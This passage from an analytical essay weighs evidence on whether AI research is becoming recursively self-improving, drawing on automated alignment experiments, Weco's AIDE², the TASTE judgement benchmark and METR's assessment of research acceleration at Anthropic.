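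Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help to train a stronger one, which is what the fifth premise requires. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best version from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours used only 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a test of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. In the test, Petri, one model draws another into difficult situations and a model judges how the second one behaves, so the result is less certain than one checked against an answer key. A successor that behaves better is not necessarily better at research, which it would need to be to speed up the next round.

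The company Weco used automated research to improve its own research agent, AIDE. AIDE improves machine-learning programs by changing the code, running each version and building on the best ones. In AIDE², introduced in July 2026, an outer loop rewrites AIDE and selects improvements under a fixed evaluation budget, according to AI Engineer's profile of the company. The fixed budget keeps a version from winning merely because it had more tries. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the loop ran for eight days and produced an agent that beat one experts had tuned by hand for two years.

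Weco called this the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. AIDE² did improve a research tool, which is closer to the fifth premise than a model getting better at puzzles. But in a recursive loop, the new agent would also have to be better than the old one at finding the next improvement, and beating a human design once can't show that. The method is also limited to research that can be scored. Weco's documentation lists only one requirement for using its optimiser, that the user can express "better" as a number.

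### Research without a score

Even careful scoring can miss damage to a model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but they measured those abilities with only 200 to 300 questions per test. The tests could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more, so every method passed, even though the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chance might explain one such drop but is unlikely to explain ten. Because the researchers judged each method separately, their rule did not catch this pattern.

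People also chose which failures to work on, all of which already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. This is evidence that agents can choose a method for a given goal, but not that they can choose the goal. A new kind of failure would have no benchmark to measure progress against. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix would take days to test. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

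Methods developed on small models also may not work on much larger ones. Testing a method on a model 4.7 times as large is useful, but NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is 275 times as large as a 2-billion-parameter model. The agents also worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, which reduces the need to extrapolate but makes each attempt more expensive.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a promising project from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons. Afterwards they agreed on 68%, counting only scores they had given with strong confidence.

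For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred it 60% of the time. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

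Small differences in a judge's accuracy add up when a researcher has to choose from a long list. Suppose a judge picks one of eight proposals by knockout, so the best proposal has to win three comparisons. If the judge chooses correctly 60% of the time, the best proposal wins about 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a coin toss. At 77% accuracy, it wins about 46% of the time.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, though, not whether the projects would have succeeded. A model with better foresight than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The weakness may also be partly due to the test's format. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly a proposal answered it. Anthropic's test of research judgement, described earlier,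 was more encouraging, but mainly at moments when a human researcher had already gone off course.

If TASTE is roughly right, a model that graded its own research plans would be poor at judging the decisions that determine how useful the scored work is. More computation wouldn't fix this, because the ground truth is how a project turns out, and that still takes months to learn. Training on experts' preferences could help, but the experts' initial disagreement suggests that such labels are noisy as well as expensive.

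### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Experiments on separate tasks can't show how much AI is speeding up a whole laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this from inside the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

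METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

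Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes a sustained acceleration much easier to see.

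The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of it, perhaps 80%. On that guess, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, but thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

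Other measures also suggest a large speedup, though its exact size is unclear. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several economic models to estimate what the figure implies for researchers' output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model implies that a researcher can produce more than twice as much, though some of his colleagues disagree.

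In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements (Benzinga, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Deciding whether a benchmark still works is research with no score to check it against, so faster progress adds to the work that is hardest to automate.

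A doubling of the pace could come entirely from scored work. If writing code and running experiments used to take half of a project's time, and AI now did both almost instantly, the pace would double even if people still made every strategic choice. Further acceleration would require AI to help with those choices. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against the idea that strategic choices limit the pace in this way, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

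This evidence doesn't separate the effect of self-grading from other causes of faster research. Claude can speed up research without judging its own work, by writing code that a test suite checks or a person reviews. Training on automatically checked answers probably helped make Claude good at coding, so METR's estimate supports the moderate version, in which such training improves coding and better coding speeds up AI research. It doesn't support the strong version to the same degree, because it doesn't show that Claude's own judgements replaced ground truth at any step. To test the strong version, Anthropic would have to record whether each research decision relied on automatic scores, a model's judgement or a person's judgement, and then compare how much each kind of work had sped up.

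### Shrinking and steady gains

A loop can improve a model in every round without being recursive. Suppose one loop adds 10 points in its first round and half as much in each round after that, while another adds 10 points every time:

| Round | Shrinking gain | Total | Steady gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 10 | 50 |
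| 10 | 0.02 | 19.98 | 10 | 100 |

The first loop makes three-quarters of its progress in two rounds and never reaches 20 points. After one round, nobody could tell the two loops apart.

A loop is recursive only if the improved model makes the next round more productive than it would otherwise have been. Steady gains don't prove this, since people might produce them without the model's help. Suppose improvements get harder to find, so the same amount of research yields half as much improvement each round as in the round before. If each new model doubles the amount of research, the gains hold steady. If it adds only 50%, each gain is three-quarters of the last, and a first gain of 10 points leads to a total that never passes 40. If it triples the amount of research, each gain is one and a half times the last, and progress accelerates.

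Most published closed loops look like the shrinking series. Qi and colleagues ran three rounds on logic puzzles and got gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, each less than a third of the one before. If that pattern continued, all later rounds together would add less than half a point. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5, 0.3 and 0.7 points, then lost 2.6. The gap that Song and colleagues measured on school mathematics almost vanished within two or three rounds. The first two models stopped improving much at 44% and 49% accuracy, well below the range near 100% where gains have to shrink.

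Loops with a reliable checker last longer but often need more and more effort. In Wilf and colleagues' largest runs, each doubling of the number of new problems added about 5 points on average. In all these loops, people designed the training procedure and the model never changed it, so they don't show whether a better model would design a better procedure. The automated alignment researchers did design training procedures, but Claude Opus 4.8 itself stayed the same while the small models improved.

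Anthropic as a whole looks different, because its measured pace has risen. But that loop also includes thousands of people, new chips and a lot of money, and METR's estimate covers only one change of pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic has just made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at its old pace. If that progress doubles the speed of research again, the next two years' worth will take six months, the two after that three months, and so on, so that all the later steps together fit within one year.

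If AI has instead given research a one-time boost by taking over most of the scored work, Anthropic will keep making progress at twice the old rate. Both forecasts fit the record so far, but the first implies progress at four times the old rate over the next six months.
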